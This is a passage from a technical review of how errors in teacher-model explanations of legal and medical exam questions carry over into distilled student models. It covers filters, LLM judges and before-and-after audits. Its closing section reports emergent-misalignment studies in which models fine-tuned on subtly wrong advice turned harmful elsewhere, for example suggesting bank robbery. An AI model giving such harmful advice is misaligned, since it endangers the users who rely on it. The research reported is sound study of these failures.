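These five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current models answer legal questions much better. Three studies from 2026 measured something similar on newer models, with very different results.

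Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, checked a single premise, the statute that governs the question. Four models reasoned step by step through 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination. The prompt did not ask for citations, but the models usually gave them. In criminal law, between 35% and 66% of the right answers did not cite the governing provision. Some of these cited no statute at all, which is an omission and not a false statement. Between 32% and 55% of the right answers in criminal law cited only other provisions.

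A model can answer a legal question correctly without citing the provision that governs it. Gemma-4-31B, a model that can run on a user's own hardware, answered one civil-law question five times and was right every time. Article 1146 of Taiwan's Civil Code governs the question, but the model never cited it. It cited three other articles in each response, and these hardly overlapped from one response to the next.

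Liao then added a sentence to the prompt for the civil-law questions, allowing the models to omit an article number if they were unsure of it. In three of the four models, the share of responses that cited an article fell from 71–90% to about 5%, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Evidently these models did not need to write the article numbers to choose an option. The opposite mismatch was also common, and 15% to 22% of all criminal-law responses cited the governing provision but gave the wrong answer.

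These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The matching program counts a response as a miss if it cites a different provision that is also relevant. None of the four models was among the strongest available. Liao also notes that multiple-choice questions let a model find the answer by elimination, so the mismatch may be smaller in open-ended work.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese law. The models worked as agents and could search for statutes and cases before answering. A judge model checked their reasoning for 19 kinds of legal error, such as citing an article that does not exist or stating the wrong deadline for an appeal. On questions with a fixed answer, the share of right answers that came with at least one such error ranged from 61% for GPT-5.4 to 78% for a model with 9 billion parameters.

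The choice of questions partly explains why the figures are so high. Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models had each failed it four times out of four. Valid reasoning is rarer on such hard questions, so α in the formula is low and the flawed share is larger. The checklist of 19 errors also gives the judge many chances to find a flaw. Experts agreed with the judge's decisions 86.9% of the time.

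The third study found almost no such problem. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, gave 12 models 531 short questions on German law, each of which required a yes or no with reasons. Of the 6,365 answers, 1,541 had the wrong decision. Another 175, or 3.6% of the answers with the right decision, applied the law to the facts weakly. The share was only about 1% for the leading commercial models, which include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

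The gap between 1% and more than 60% must therefore come mainly from the questions and the grading. The German questions were not selected for difficulty, and the answers were short. The judge model gave each answer a single mark for how well it applied the law to the facts, so one false sentence in an otherwise good answer would not necessarily make it "weak". The judge marked legal knowledge separately, and a misstated rule might have lowered that mark instead.

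The stricter way of counting is more relevant for training data, because a student also learns from a false sentence in an answer that a grader would pass as a whole. But it also counts flaws that would probably do a student little harm, such as a true but irrelevant premise or the word "ambiguous" in Marla's case.

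## Filters that decide which explanations are kept

Developers usually discard part of what the teacher writes before training the student. The simplest filters check only the final answer. Others compare several explanations of the same question or examine each premise separately. These filters can catch more errors, but they also discard sound explanations.

### The final answer

An answer filter keeps an explanation only if its final answer matches the key, so it keeps every flawed explanation that ends in the right answer. By GPT-4o's own grading, about 40% of its right answers on the civil procedure questions had flawed explanations.

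Some explanations pass an answer filter without supporting the answer. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 explanations by GPT-3, an early large model, and found that 37% did not justify the answer and 42% added nothing to the information in the question. In one example, the question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. GPT-3 concludes that they would not, because the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. The expected answer is no, so an answer filter would keep this explanation.

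When the teacher is shown the answer, a filter that keeps only explanations with the right answer removes almost nothing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect training in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the answer and a request to arrive at it. The researchers kept only the solutions with the right answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, while the copy trained on solutions written with it scored 78.9%. A medical audit, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), also found that selecting for right answers did not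 remove the extra errors in a trained student's steps.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the presence of the answer. When the prompt included the answer but instructed the model to derive it first, the score recovered to 90.7%. Cai and colleagues' instruction to treat the answer only as a reference may therefore have helped. Lee and colleagues found no drop in scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which resemble legal exam questions more closely than MATH-500 does. But those tests score only the chosen option, so they would not detect whether a student model had learned to guess an answer and then argue for it.

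Some filters are meant to detect signs that the teacher worked backwards from the answer. Lee and colleagues split the solutions written with the answer shown by where the answer first appears. A student trained on those that state it in the first fifth of the reasoning scored 64.2%, against 86.2% for a student trained on the rest. To find abrupt jumps to the conclusion, the filter in *HEAL* (2026) compares how surprising each step is with how confident a model is in the known answer after reading that step. The developer then discards the most suspicious solutions, for example the top 20%. Neither method would catch a legal explanation that goes step by step from a false rule to the supplied verdict, because it neither states the answer early nor jumps to it.

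### The teacher's agreement with itself

An invented question has no independent answer key, so Chlapanis and colleagues discarded the 30% or so to which GPT-3.5 gave two different answers. To measure the effect of this consistency filter, they also trained a student without it and compared the two on 185 development items:

| Invented questions | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 55.87 | 66.70 |
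| Without the filter | 51.14 | 69.41 |

The filter raised F1 by almost five points and lowered accuracy by almost three points, which is about five items. Both can happen if the student trained on filtered explanations marks more candidates as correct. It then finds more of the few right ones, which raises F1, but also accepts more wrong ones, which lowers accuracy. F1 is the better guide here because most of the candidates are wrong.

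The experiment is small, however, and the filter changed the amount of data as well as its quality. If the unfiltered student trained on everything GPT-3.5 generated, it had about 40% more invented questions. Some of the gain in F1 may come from training on fewer invented questions, especially since a second round of mutations also lowered the student's F1.

The filter reduces errors that vary between attempts. If GPT-3.5 chooses a particular wrong option in 30% of attempts, and its two attempts are independent, it chooses that option both times only 9% of the time. If it makes the mistake in every attempt, the question always passes. GPT-3.5 may have made this kind of error when it twice mistook a clause for a choice of Arizona law. The filter also compares only the chosen option, so a bad reason for rejecting one of the other three does not affect whether the question is kept.

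Larger teachers may not solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions sixteen times each. They called an error self-consistent if all sixteen answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but at least as many self-consistent ones. A detector based on disagreement among the answers did no better than chance on the self-consistent errors, which follows almost directly from their definition. More worryingly, asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on these errors.

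A different model is a better check. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A developer could therefore have one model write the question and another answer it. But models may share more errors in law than in trivia. For example, many make the same mistake about Marla's domicile.

### Agreement among several explanations

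In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model solve the same problem several times and look for agreement among individual steps. They expect correct steps to recur and mistakes to vary.

They first tried a simpler remedy, giving the model the correct answer. They tested four models on finding faulty steps in existing solutions and on writing good explanations. Having the answer made no significant difference to finding faulty steps in 11 of 12 comparisons. The written explanations improved for all four models on only one of four datasets, where the scoring compared the text with a field that contained the correct option. On a set of arithmetic problems, the explanations got slightly worse. This suggests that flawed explanations do not come mainly from uncertainty about the answer, and that supplying the answer corrects the label without repairing the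 reasoning.

Their own method, CRAFT, builds a new explanation from the steps that several attempts share:

1. A model solves the problem five times.
2. A program collects the words that are common across the five solutions. It deletes steps whose wording has unusually little in common with them.
3. A model turns each solution into a graph, with steps as points and logical connections as links. Each link gets a weight between 0 and 1, based on the model's confidence in it and the overlap in wording between the two steps.
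4. The program merges the graphs and averages each link's weight over the five solutions, counting zero where the link is absent. It deletes links with an average below 0.3, and any step that has no links left.
5. A model writes a new explanation from the remaining steps, in order.

CRAFT had the best accuracy in seven of eight comparisons on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. On one set of olympiad problems, it reached 63.2% with GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 57.6% for a majority vote over the final answers. When Ling and colleagues used one solution instead of five, accuracy fell by at most 6.1 points and in one case rose, so agreement among solutions accounts for only part of the gain. Much of it seems to come from rewriting the solution as a few ordered steps. None of the tests involved law or a student model trained on the results.

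The threshold in step 4 would be risky for legal arguments. A link that appears in only one of the five solutions has an average weight of at most 0.2, so the program always deletes it, along with any step that only one solution contains. In the skiing case, if four explanations jumped from *Klaxon* to Vermont law and only the fifth added that Rhode Island applies the law of the place of injury, the program would delete that step even though it completes the argument.

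Shared wording is also a crude measure of legal agreement, since "removal waives the objection" and "removal does not waive the objection" use nearly the same words. Ling and colleagues warn that their method can amplify wrong reasoning on hard problems, where many solutions share it.

### Quotations and written rules

A program can also compare an explanation with a source. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,915 examples on Canadian federal law. One model wrote questions from the text of a statute. A second, from a different company, answered them and quoted the provisions it relied on. A program then searched the statute for every quotation. It accepted quotations made up of separate fragments, because the second model often joined the opening words of a section to the relevant paragraph and skipped the text between them. If it could not find every fragment, the researchers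 removed the question.

This check removes invented quotations, which an answer filter cannot do, but it does not test whether the provision supports the argument. GPT-3.5's explanation about Alex and Carter would pass, because their contract does provide that disputes will be resolved in Arizona. A quotation assembled from fragments could also leave out an exception that stood between them. Xu and colleagues had a third model judge the reasoning in only a sample of the examples, and they kept the examples it had not judged. They also asked a Canadian legal expert to review some examples, but the expert did not finish in time.

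Genuine quotations in the training data did not guarantee genuine quotations from the student. With the statute in its prompt, the trained 4-billion-parameter student still produced quotations that the program could not trace 19.5% of the time. Without the statute, it did so 83.2% of the time.

A developer needs explicit rules to check the inference as well as the quotation. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) used sets of such rules for three subjects, including insider trading. Each step in an explanation has to state its evidence, the rule it applies and the resulting decision. A large model that has the rules and the correct conclusion then marks the step as verified, violated or, if the rules or the evidence cannot settle it, unresolved.

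On the legal cases, this evaluator found 96.9% of the faulty steps, and 98.6% of the faults it reported were real. With the written rules, 4.4% of the trained students' right conclusions rested on faulty reasoning, averaged over the three subjects. That share rose to 15.8% when the teacher judged steps from its own knowledge instead.

Even for a subject as narrow as insider trading, someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Doing the same for all of civil procedure would be a large project, and some of its standards, such as whether a "substantial part" of the events took place in a district, are hard to turn into a test.

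### A language model as judge

Without written rules, developers usually have a language model grade the explanation. Li and colleagues had a model rate explanations from 1 to 10 on the quality of their reasoning, their consistency with the answer, and other qualities such as conciseness, and kept the high-scoring examples. Cai and colleagues also used a model as a judge, but acknowledge that they did not evaluate the trained student's step-by-step reasoning.

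Mishra and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with human graders on 120 explanations. GPT-4o checked every premise in four separate procedures, one for any error and the others for misinterpretations, irrelevant premises and factual hallucinations. A final prompt combined the results. The judge found 84% to 91% of the premises that people had marked as flawed, depending on which model had written them, and passed 86% to 94% of those that people had accepted. Because most premises were sound, false alarms still made up more than a quarter of the premises that the judge flagged.

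The judge missed many factual hallucinations when it used a single prompt, so the researchers had GPT-4o write questions about the facts in a premise and then answer them from the text of the case. If an answer contradicted the premise, the judge reported a hallucination. The judge also often mislabeled errors, for example calling a misinterpretation an irrelevant premise. This matters little for a filter, which only has to detect that something is wrong, but a developer who wanted to correct the error would need the right label.

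Omissions are a bigger problem. The judge could not detect when a right conclusion rested on incomplete premises, so it would probably pass the explanation of the skiing case that leaves out Rhode Island's rule. The judge also needs the expert's answer to detect misinterpretations. A developer who has an expert's analysis for every question could have the teacher reword it instead.

Results also depend heavily on which model is the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash and used the same prompts, the judge flagged 78% of the flawed premises in Mistral-7B's explanations but passed only 21% of the sound ones. With this judge, a filter that discarded every explanation with a flagged premise would reject nearly all of them.

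Other model judges have been too lenient. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned Korean court judgments into lists of the issues that a good explanation should cover, with the court's conclusion on each. Two groups of licensed lawyers and ten models used these lists to grade explanations of 44 cases. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between the two groups of lawyers was 0.87, while agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini models ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose errors the researchers examined more closely, tended to give credit for legal concepts that only resembled the right ones. Such a model might well accept a forum-selection clause as a choice-of-law clause.

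Good style can also mislead a grading model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which covers a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, the grading model overrated style and length and sometimes scored fatally flawed answers close to a pass.

Human experts sometimes disagree too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, and three models gave it 5.5 or 6. Before tuning an LLM judge to match experts, a developer would have to decide how serious such an omission is.

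### How much a judge could remove

The figures for GPT-4o allow a rough estimate of what a judge would add to an answer filter. Of 100 explanations, about 74 have the right answer, and about 29 of those 74 are flawed. Suppose every explanation has five premises, each flawed explanation has one bad premise, and the developer discards an explanation if the judge flags any premise in it. The judge flags 87% of bad premises and passes 90% of sound ones.

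A sound explanation survives if the judge passes all five premises:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A flawed explanation survives if the judge misses the bad premise and passes the other four:

0.13 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.085

| | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer filter | 45 | 29 | about 40% |
| After the judge as well | 27 | 2 or 3 | about 9% |

The judge removes more than nine tenths of the flawed explanations, but also about 41% of the sound ones.

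This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. They probably cluster, because a judge that misunderstands a rule is likely to misjudge every premise that uses it. If all the false alarms fell on one explanation in ten, the developer would lose only 10% of the sound explanations, and the flawed share would be about 8%.

A lower detection rate would matter more. The flawed premises in the hand-graded sample came mostly from explanations with wrong answers, and errors that still lead to the right answer may be harder to spot. If the judge found only 60% of these errors, about 22% of the remaining explanations would be flawed. The initial split into 45 sound and 29 flawed explanations is also uncertain, because it comes from the same automatic evaluator.

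Longer explanations are more likely to fail the filter. If explanations had ten premises instead of five, the developer would lose 65% of the sound ones, so the student would learn mostly from short arguments. The developer could instead delete only the bad steps. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) describes both approaches on general reasoning data, pruning steps from a set of about 1,000 solutions and selecting 1,000 solutions with no bad steps from a pool of 159,000.

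Few legal datasets are large enough for such strict selection. Pruning keeps more of the data, but later steps in a legal argument often depend on the deleted step. In the copyright example, deleting the false premise that Sophia's home makes New York a proper venue would leave the conclusion that New York is proper without any stated reason.

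## How errors in explanations change the student

Nearly all the terms in the student's loss come from text that an answer filter never checked, and the largest corrections come from words the student did not expect. After a long argument against a candidate answer, the word "incorrect" is easy to predict and adds almost nothing to the loss. The words that make a legal explanation true or false, such as the name of a rule, the length of a deadline or a "not" before "waived", are harder to predict.

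### Three routes from explanation to error

In the simplest case, the student copies a false rule. If several training explanations include the rule that venue is proper where the plaintiff lives, the student learns to write that rule and will probably apply it to new cases. A developer can prevent this by finding and correcting the false statements.

A student can also learn an expert's style without the knowledge behind it, even from explanations that are true. Suppose a teacher often rejects a candidate answer by citing the exact deadline for a motion. The student learns to cite a deadline at that point in the argument, and if it does not know the right one for a new question, it writes a plausible number instead. Checking the teacher's text for errors would not prevent this, because the deadlines in it are correct.

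When the teacher is shown the answer before it writes an explanation, the student may also learn to start from an answer and argue toward it. The student is not given the answer, so it may guess one and then write reasons for it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect. When explanations do not really support their answers, a student can learn to connect the question directly with the answer. It may then write a sound explanation followed by a wrong answer, or a flawed explanation followed by a right one.

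### A medical audit before and after training

The closest controlled test of these effects comes from medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues judged the individual steps of a student's explanations before and after training. The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA and follow the style of the US medical licensing exam.

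The teacher wrote two explanations for each of 10,178 training questions. It first answered without seeing the answer key, and the researchers kept the explanations that ended in the right answer. If it got a question wrong five times in a row, they showed it the correct option and asked it to reason toward it. Only 870 of the 20,356 explanations, or 4.3%, were written this way.

The researchers then tested the student on 1,273 new questions. For each question they took one explanation from before training and one from after, and split both into steps. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, was given the question, the answer key and a single step, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence. It marked each step correct, wrong or uncertain. The step error rate is the share of steps marked wrong, excluding the uncertain ones. Two clinicians also judged a sample of 450 steps without knowing which model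 had written them.

| | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Accuracy, vote over 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% | |
| Step error rate, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Step error rate, questions right both times | 22.1% | 37.5% | |
| Step error rate, first clinician | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Step error rate, second clinician | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

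The training improved the student on the usual measures. It answered more questions correctly, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. But half of its judged steps now contained an error. On a second set of medical exam questions, its accuracy barely changed (59.6% before, 59.4% after), while its step error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%.

In one MedQA question, the student picks the right option, D, both before and after training. Before training, its step about option C is correct. After training, the student mistakes an impaired ability to dilute urine for an impaired ability to concentrate it in that step. An answer filter would keep both explanations. Across the 784 questions that the student got right both times, the step error rate rose by about 15 percentage points.

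Accuracy could improve because the vote is only among four options. Training turned 159 wrong votes into right ones and 40 right votes into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the untrained student's second most common answer, so a modest shift in its answers was enough to put that option first, without any added medical knowledge.

After training, the judge found about 3.2 wrong steps per explanation, up from 2.4. The number of correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2 because the trained student wrote shorter explanations. Both changes raised the error rate. Some of the missing correct steps may have been easy ones, although leaving out headings and other structural text made little difference to the result.

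The size of the increase depends on the judge. Two smaller judge models also found more errors after training, by 8 to 14 points, but they left more than half of the steps undecided. Counting all those steps as correct almost eliminates the increase. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence. Each clinician found an increase of about 13 points, and most of the errors they marked were substantial medical falsehoods. They agreed with each other on 81.6% of the steps. Jiang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the untrained student's steps as fluent prose and the trained student's as a numbered outline. The gap stayed just as large, so style alone does not explain the judge's results.

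### Where the extra errors came from

Copying cannot explain most of the increase, because the trained student's step error rate was almost three times the teacher's. Qwen3-14B also makes more errors than DeepSeek-V3.2, with 31.5% of its steps wrong in a separate check on 500 of the questions. Yet the student trained on Qwen3-14B's explanations had a step error rate of 41.1%, lower than that of the student trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's. If students mainly copied their teachers' errors, the weaker teacher should have produced the worse student.

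The answer-shown explanations, which made up 4.3% of the training data, seem to have contributed to the increase in errors. When Jiang and colleagues removed them and retrained the student, the average increase in a question's step error rate on the first 500 test questions fell by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

That estimate has two weaknesses. The researchers trained each student only once, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. The explanations they removed were also for questions that the teacher had repeatedly failed to answer. Those explanations may have contained more errors because the questions were hard, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of showing the answer.

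The researchers also tested whether the trained student picked an answer first and then argued for it. They cut off the student's explanations at different points and measured the probability it gave each option. Before the explanation began, the untrained student gave an average probability of 0.75 to the option it would eventually choose. The trained student gave 0.64, and it settled on its final answer later in the explanation. This is evidence that arguing for an early guess isn't the main cause, at least for a student that saw few explanations written with the answer already shown.

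Three quarters of the increase remained without those explanations. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without being able to support each claim, though they say they have not fully identified the mechanism. The results for larger students fit this account fairly well. The step error rate rose from 31.5% to 37.9% for a 14-billion-parameter student and from 22.8% to 30.6% for a 32-billion-parameter one, much less than for Qwen3-8B. Larger models have more knowledge, so they can fill in more of the claims correctly. Readers get little warning of the problem, since the trained student used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before.

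### Where the effect disappeared

In two further tests, training did not make the explanations clearly worse. One used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A separate Qwen3-8B student's score rose from 92.6% to 94.6%, and its step error rate hardly changed, going from 9.2% to 8.6%. The student already knew most of the science, and the explanations were short and closely tied to the answers.

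The other test used Mistral-7B, an older and weaker student, on the medical questions. Its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its step error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this model had so much to learn that the explanations improved its reasoning as well as its answers. But the improvement in reasoning is doubtful, because the judge reached no verdict on 14.9% of the steps after training, compared with 0.1% before. Counting those steps as wrong would cancel the whole gain.

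Weakness does not seem typical of models of this size. The main result also held for Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different company than Qwen3-8B. Llama's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 73.6%, and its step error rate rose from 31.2% to 45.5%.

### Traces of the supplied answer

Few of the explanations in the medical audit were answer-shown. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, trained a student on nothing else. Their teacher, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, received 18,388 descriptions of patients with rare diseases, each with the correct diagnosis. The researchers instructed it to save any explicit use of the diagnosis for the end. Its reasoning nevertheless included sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". ("Ground truth" is a technical term for the correct label.)

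A student with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on these explanations and then diagnosed 2,000 new cases from the descriptions alone. 33.9% of its responses included a supposed "ground truth" diagnosis, although the input contained none. The disease named was wrong in 89.1% of those responses, and three quarters of the time the student then gave the same wrong disease as its diagnosis.

The researchers trained a second student on the same explanations after a program had deleted these phrases. The second student wrote such a phrase in only 3 of the 2,000 cases, and its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the first student and 15.5% for the teacher. The difference between the students was larger in the 604 cases where the first student named a wrong "ground truth": the first got 2.7% right and the second 10.6%. In the 74 cases where the first student named the right disease, it got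 77% right and the second student got 50%.

These comparisons do not fully isolate the cause, because Singh and colleagues grouped the cases by what the first student wrote, and some groups may have been easier than others. The test is also a weak measure of reasoning. A simple search for the training case with the most similar words got 39.4% right, twice as many as their best model.

The filter removed only the sentences that gave the answer away, so any reasons the teacher had made up to fit the diagnosis stayed in the training data.

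### Accuracy after training on scrambled or false explanations

The rare-disease filter improved accuracy, but worse explanations do not always lead to worse answers. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) scrambled the words of their training explanations and varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. They gave three small students three tests of common-sense questions. The table shows the results for GPT-2, a model from 2019, on one test.

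| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2% |
| Scrambled explanation, then answer | 34.6% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9% |
| Answer, then scrambled explanation | 69.6% |

If the answer comes first, a garbled explanation can't mislead the student, because it answers before writing any explanation. The explanation's words still help during training, perhaps because they link the question with the answer, and a few key words from each explanation worked about as well as the full text. If the explanation comes first, the student has to write it before answering, and scrambling the explanations severely hurt the student's performance.

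*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tests what happens when the content of an explanation is false, which the scrambling experiment did not do because a scrambled explanation still contains the right words. The researchers used questions that come with a passage or a list of facts, and wrote the explanations with a program so that they could be sure which ones were true. In one dataset, each explanation named the correct question type and the relevant fact. In a second, the program picked a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer.

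One question is which employer Morus Hasratyan worked for while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A student trained on false explanations wrote that it needed to use the fact that he worked for the Royal Air Force College in February 1959, but it still answered "History Museum of Armenia".

The table shows the accuracy of the students' final answers on three sets of questions.

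| Questions | Student | True explanations | False explanations | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
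| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.5% |

Students trained on false explanations answered more accurately than those trained on true ones in three of the seven comparisons, and less accurately in the other four. True explanations therefore had some value, but a developer could not rely on accuracy to reveal it. The false explanations did affect the students' reasoning. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B identified the question type correctly 47% of the time after training on true explanations and 20% of the time after training on false ones.

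The student can easily ignore the explanation on these questions, because the answer is somewhere in the text it receives. But *Shape of Thought* (2025) found a similar result on harder reasoning tasks, where students trained on explanations by other models could do better than students trained on human explanations, even when the models' final answers were wrong. The paper attributes this to style, since model-written explanations are closer to what the student would have written itself.

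Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect bad explanations. On CoTemp QA, a developer who compared the two datasets by accuracy would have chosen the false one for both of the smallest students. In the medical audit, accuracy would not have shown a large increase in errors. Even in the rare-disease study, where accuracy did reveal the problem, it fell by only 2.4 percentage points when a third of the responses contained contaminated phrases. On the 98 test items of the civil procedure competition, a drop of that size would be two or three answers, which could easily be chance.

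### Would a legal student change in the same way?

Jiang and colleagues expect explanations to get worse when a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked, the claims in the explanation require specialist knowledge, and the student is good enough to imitate an expert but still has a lot to learn. Legal questions clearly meet the first condition, since many false arguments can lead to a label such as "incorrect".

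How much the student has to know depends on the dataset. Glannon's introductions usually supply the rule, so the student can often copy it. This makes the civil procedure questions somewhat safer than MedQA, though the student can still misapply the rule. The Chinese exam questions that Cai and colleagues used are more like MedQA, because the student has to recall the statutes.

The student's ability is harder to judge. Llama-2-7B, the student that Chlapanis and colleagues trained, dates from 2023 and may be closer in ability to Mistral-7B than to Qwen3-8B. Mistral-7B did only somewhat better than guessing on Glannon's multiple-choice questions. Good explanations might improve both the answers and the reasoning of a student at that level. The risk is probably greater for newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which write much more convincing legal prose.

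The problem could be worse with existing legal datasets than in the medical audit, because they have a larger share of answer-shown explanations (100% in the work of Kang and colleagues) and weaker teachers. The clinicians found errors in only 4% to 8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's medical steps, while in the study by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged 39% of GPT-3.5's premises as faulty. Copying may have been a minor route in medicine only because the teacher made few errors.

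No published study seems to have repeated the medical audit in law by measuring how often a student's steps are wrong before and after training. *LegalDrill* (2026) compares a small model's reasoning before and after training on one randomly selected legal question. The trained model no longer makes the original error, but one example does not give an error rate. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that two stages of training raised scores on a Chinese legal benchmark from 0.34 to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.64 to 0.78 for Qwen3-8B. Scores of this kind also improved in the medical audit. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) does audit legal reasoning, but for faithfulness, meaning whether the reasons a model writes are the ones that determined its answer, which can be true even when those reasons are legally wrong.

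A legal audit would not have to be large. The clinicians in Jiang and colleagues' study each judged 450 steps, which was enough to confirm the direction of the result.

### Training on deliberately wrong legal advice

Some researchers have trained models on legal text containing deliberate errors. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including law, and answer them in three ways: correctly, with obvious errors and with subtle errors. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

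The copies trained on wrong advice also behaved badly outside the subject of their training, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. One copy, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, first suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Wrong advice led to a similar degree of misalignment in every subject, and subtle errors led to slightly more than obvious ones. The copies trained on correct advice did not show the effect.

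In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful legal advice. The models answered eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 16.7% and 25.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good legal advice.

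All the answers in those legal datasets were wrong, which is unlikely to happen by accident. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions and trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of each mixture. A judge model then rated the trained models' answers to 100 legal questions. The table shows how many it rated as dangerous or harmful.

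| Wrong answers in the training data | Dangerous answers, obvious errors | Dangerous answers, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87 | 76 |
| 75% | 37 | 9 |
| 50% | 6 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o gave no dangerous answers before it was trained on data containing errors. After training with subtle legal errors, 46.5% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when 90% of the training data was wrong, and none were when 75% was wrong. The OpenAI researchers found a lower threshold in health, where making 25% of the training answers subtly wrong was enough to cause mild misalignment. The two teams used different graders, so it is unclear whether misalignment takes a higher share of wrong data in law than in health.

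Ouyang and colleagues, two of whom work for a data services company, warn in their abstract that performance degrades dramatically when even 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect. The counts of dangerous legal answers do not support this. The number of answers rated "excellent" did fall from 78 to 9, even when 90% of the training data was correct. But the researchers did not train a model on entirely correct data, so the drop might come from the style of the training answers rather than the errors.

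A teacher's accidental errors are much less likely than bad advice to make a student malicious. The OpenAI researchers think that training on bad advice strengthens features that represent a harmful or sarcastic character, because such a character would give that advice. Accidental errors have no common purpose, so no such character would account for both a false rule about venue in one explanation and a missing step about Rhode Island law in another. Most accidental errors also appear among true statements, in an explanation that ends in the right answer.

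The cause of an error matters much less to whether the student copies it. One of the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained mostly on subtle errors produced the outdated claim that US patents go to the first person to invent something, although the country now gives priority to the first inventor to file. A teacher whose training text was out of date could make the same mistake by accident, and the student would be just as likely to repeat it.

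## What legal experts found in a trained student's explanations

In a civil procedure experiment published in June 2024, Chlapanis and colleagues asked legal experts to read the student's explanations, which developers of legal models still rarely do. The student, Llama-2-7B, and the teacher, a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5, are both far behind current models, so the scores are a poor guide to what a student could achieve now. They do help to interpret the experts' review.

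### Scores on the test questions

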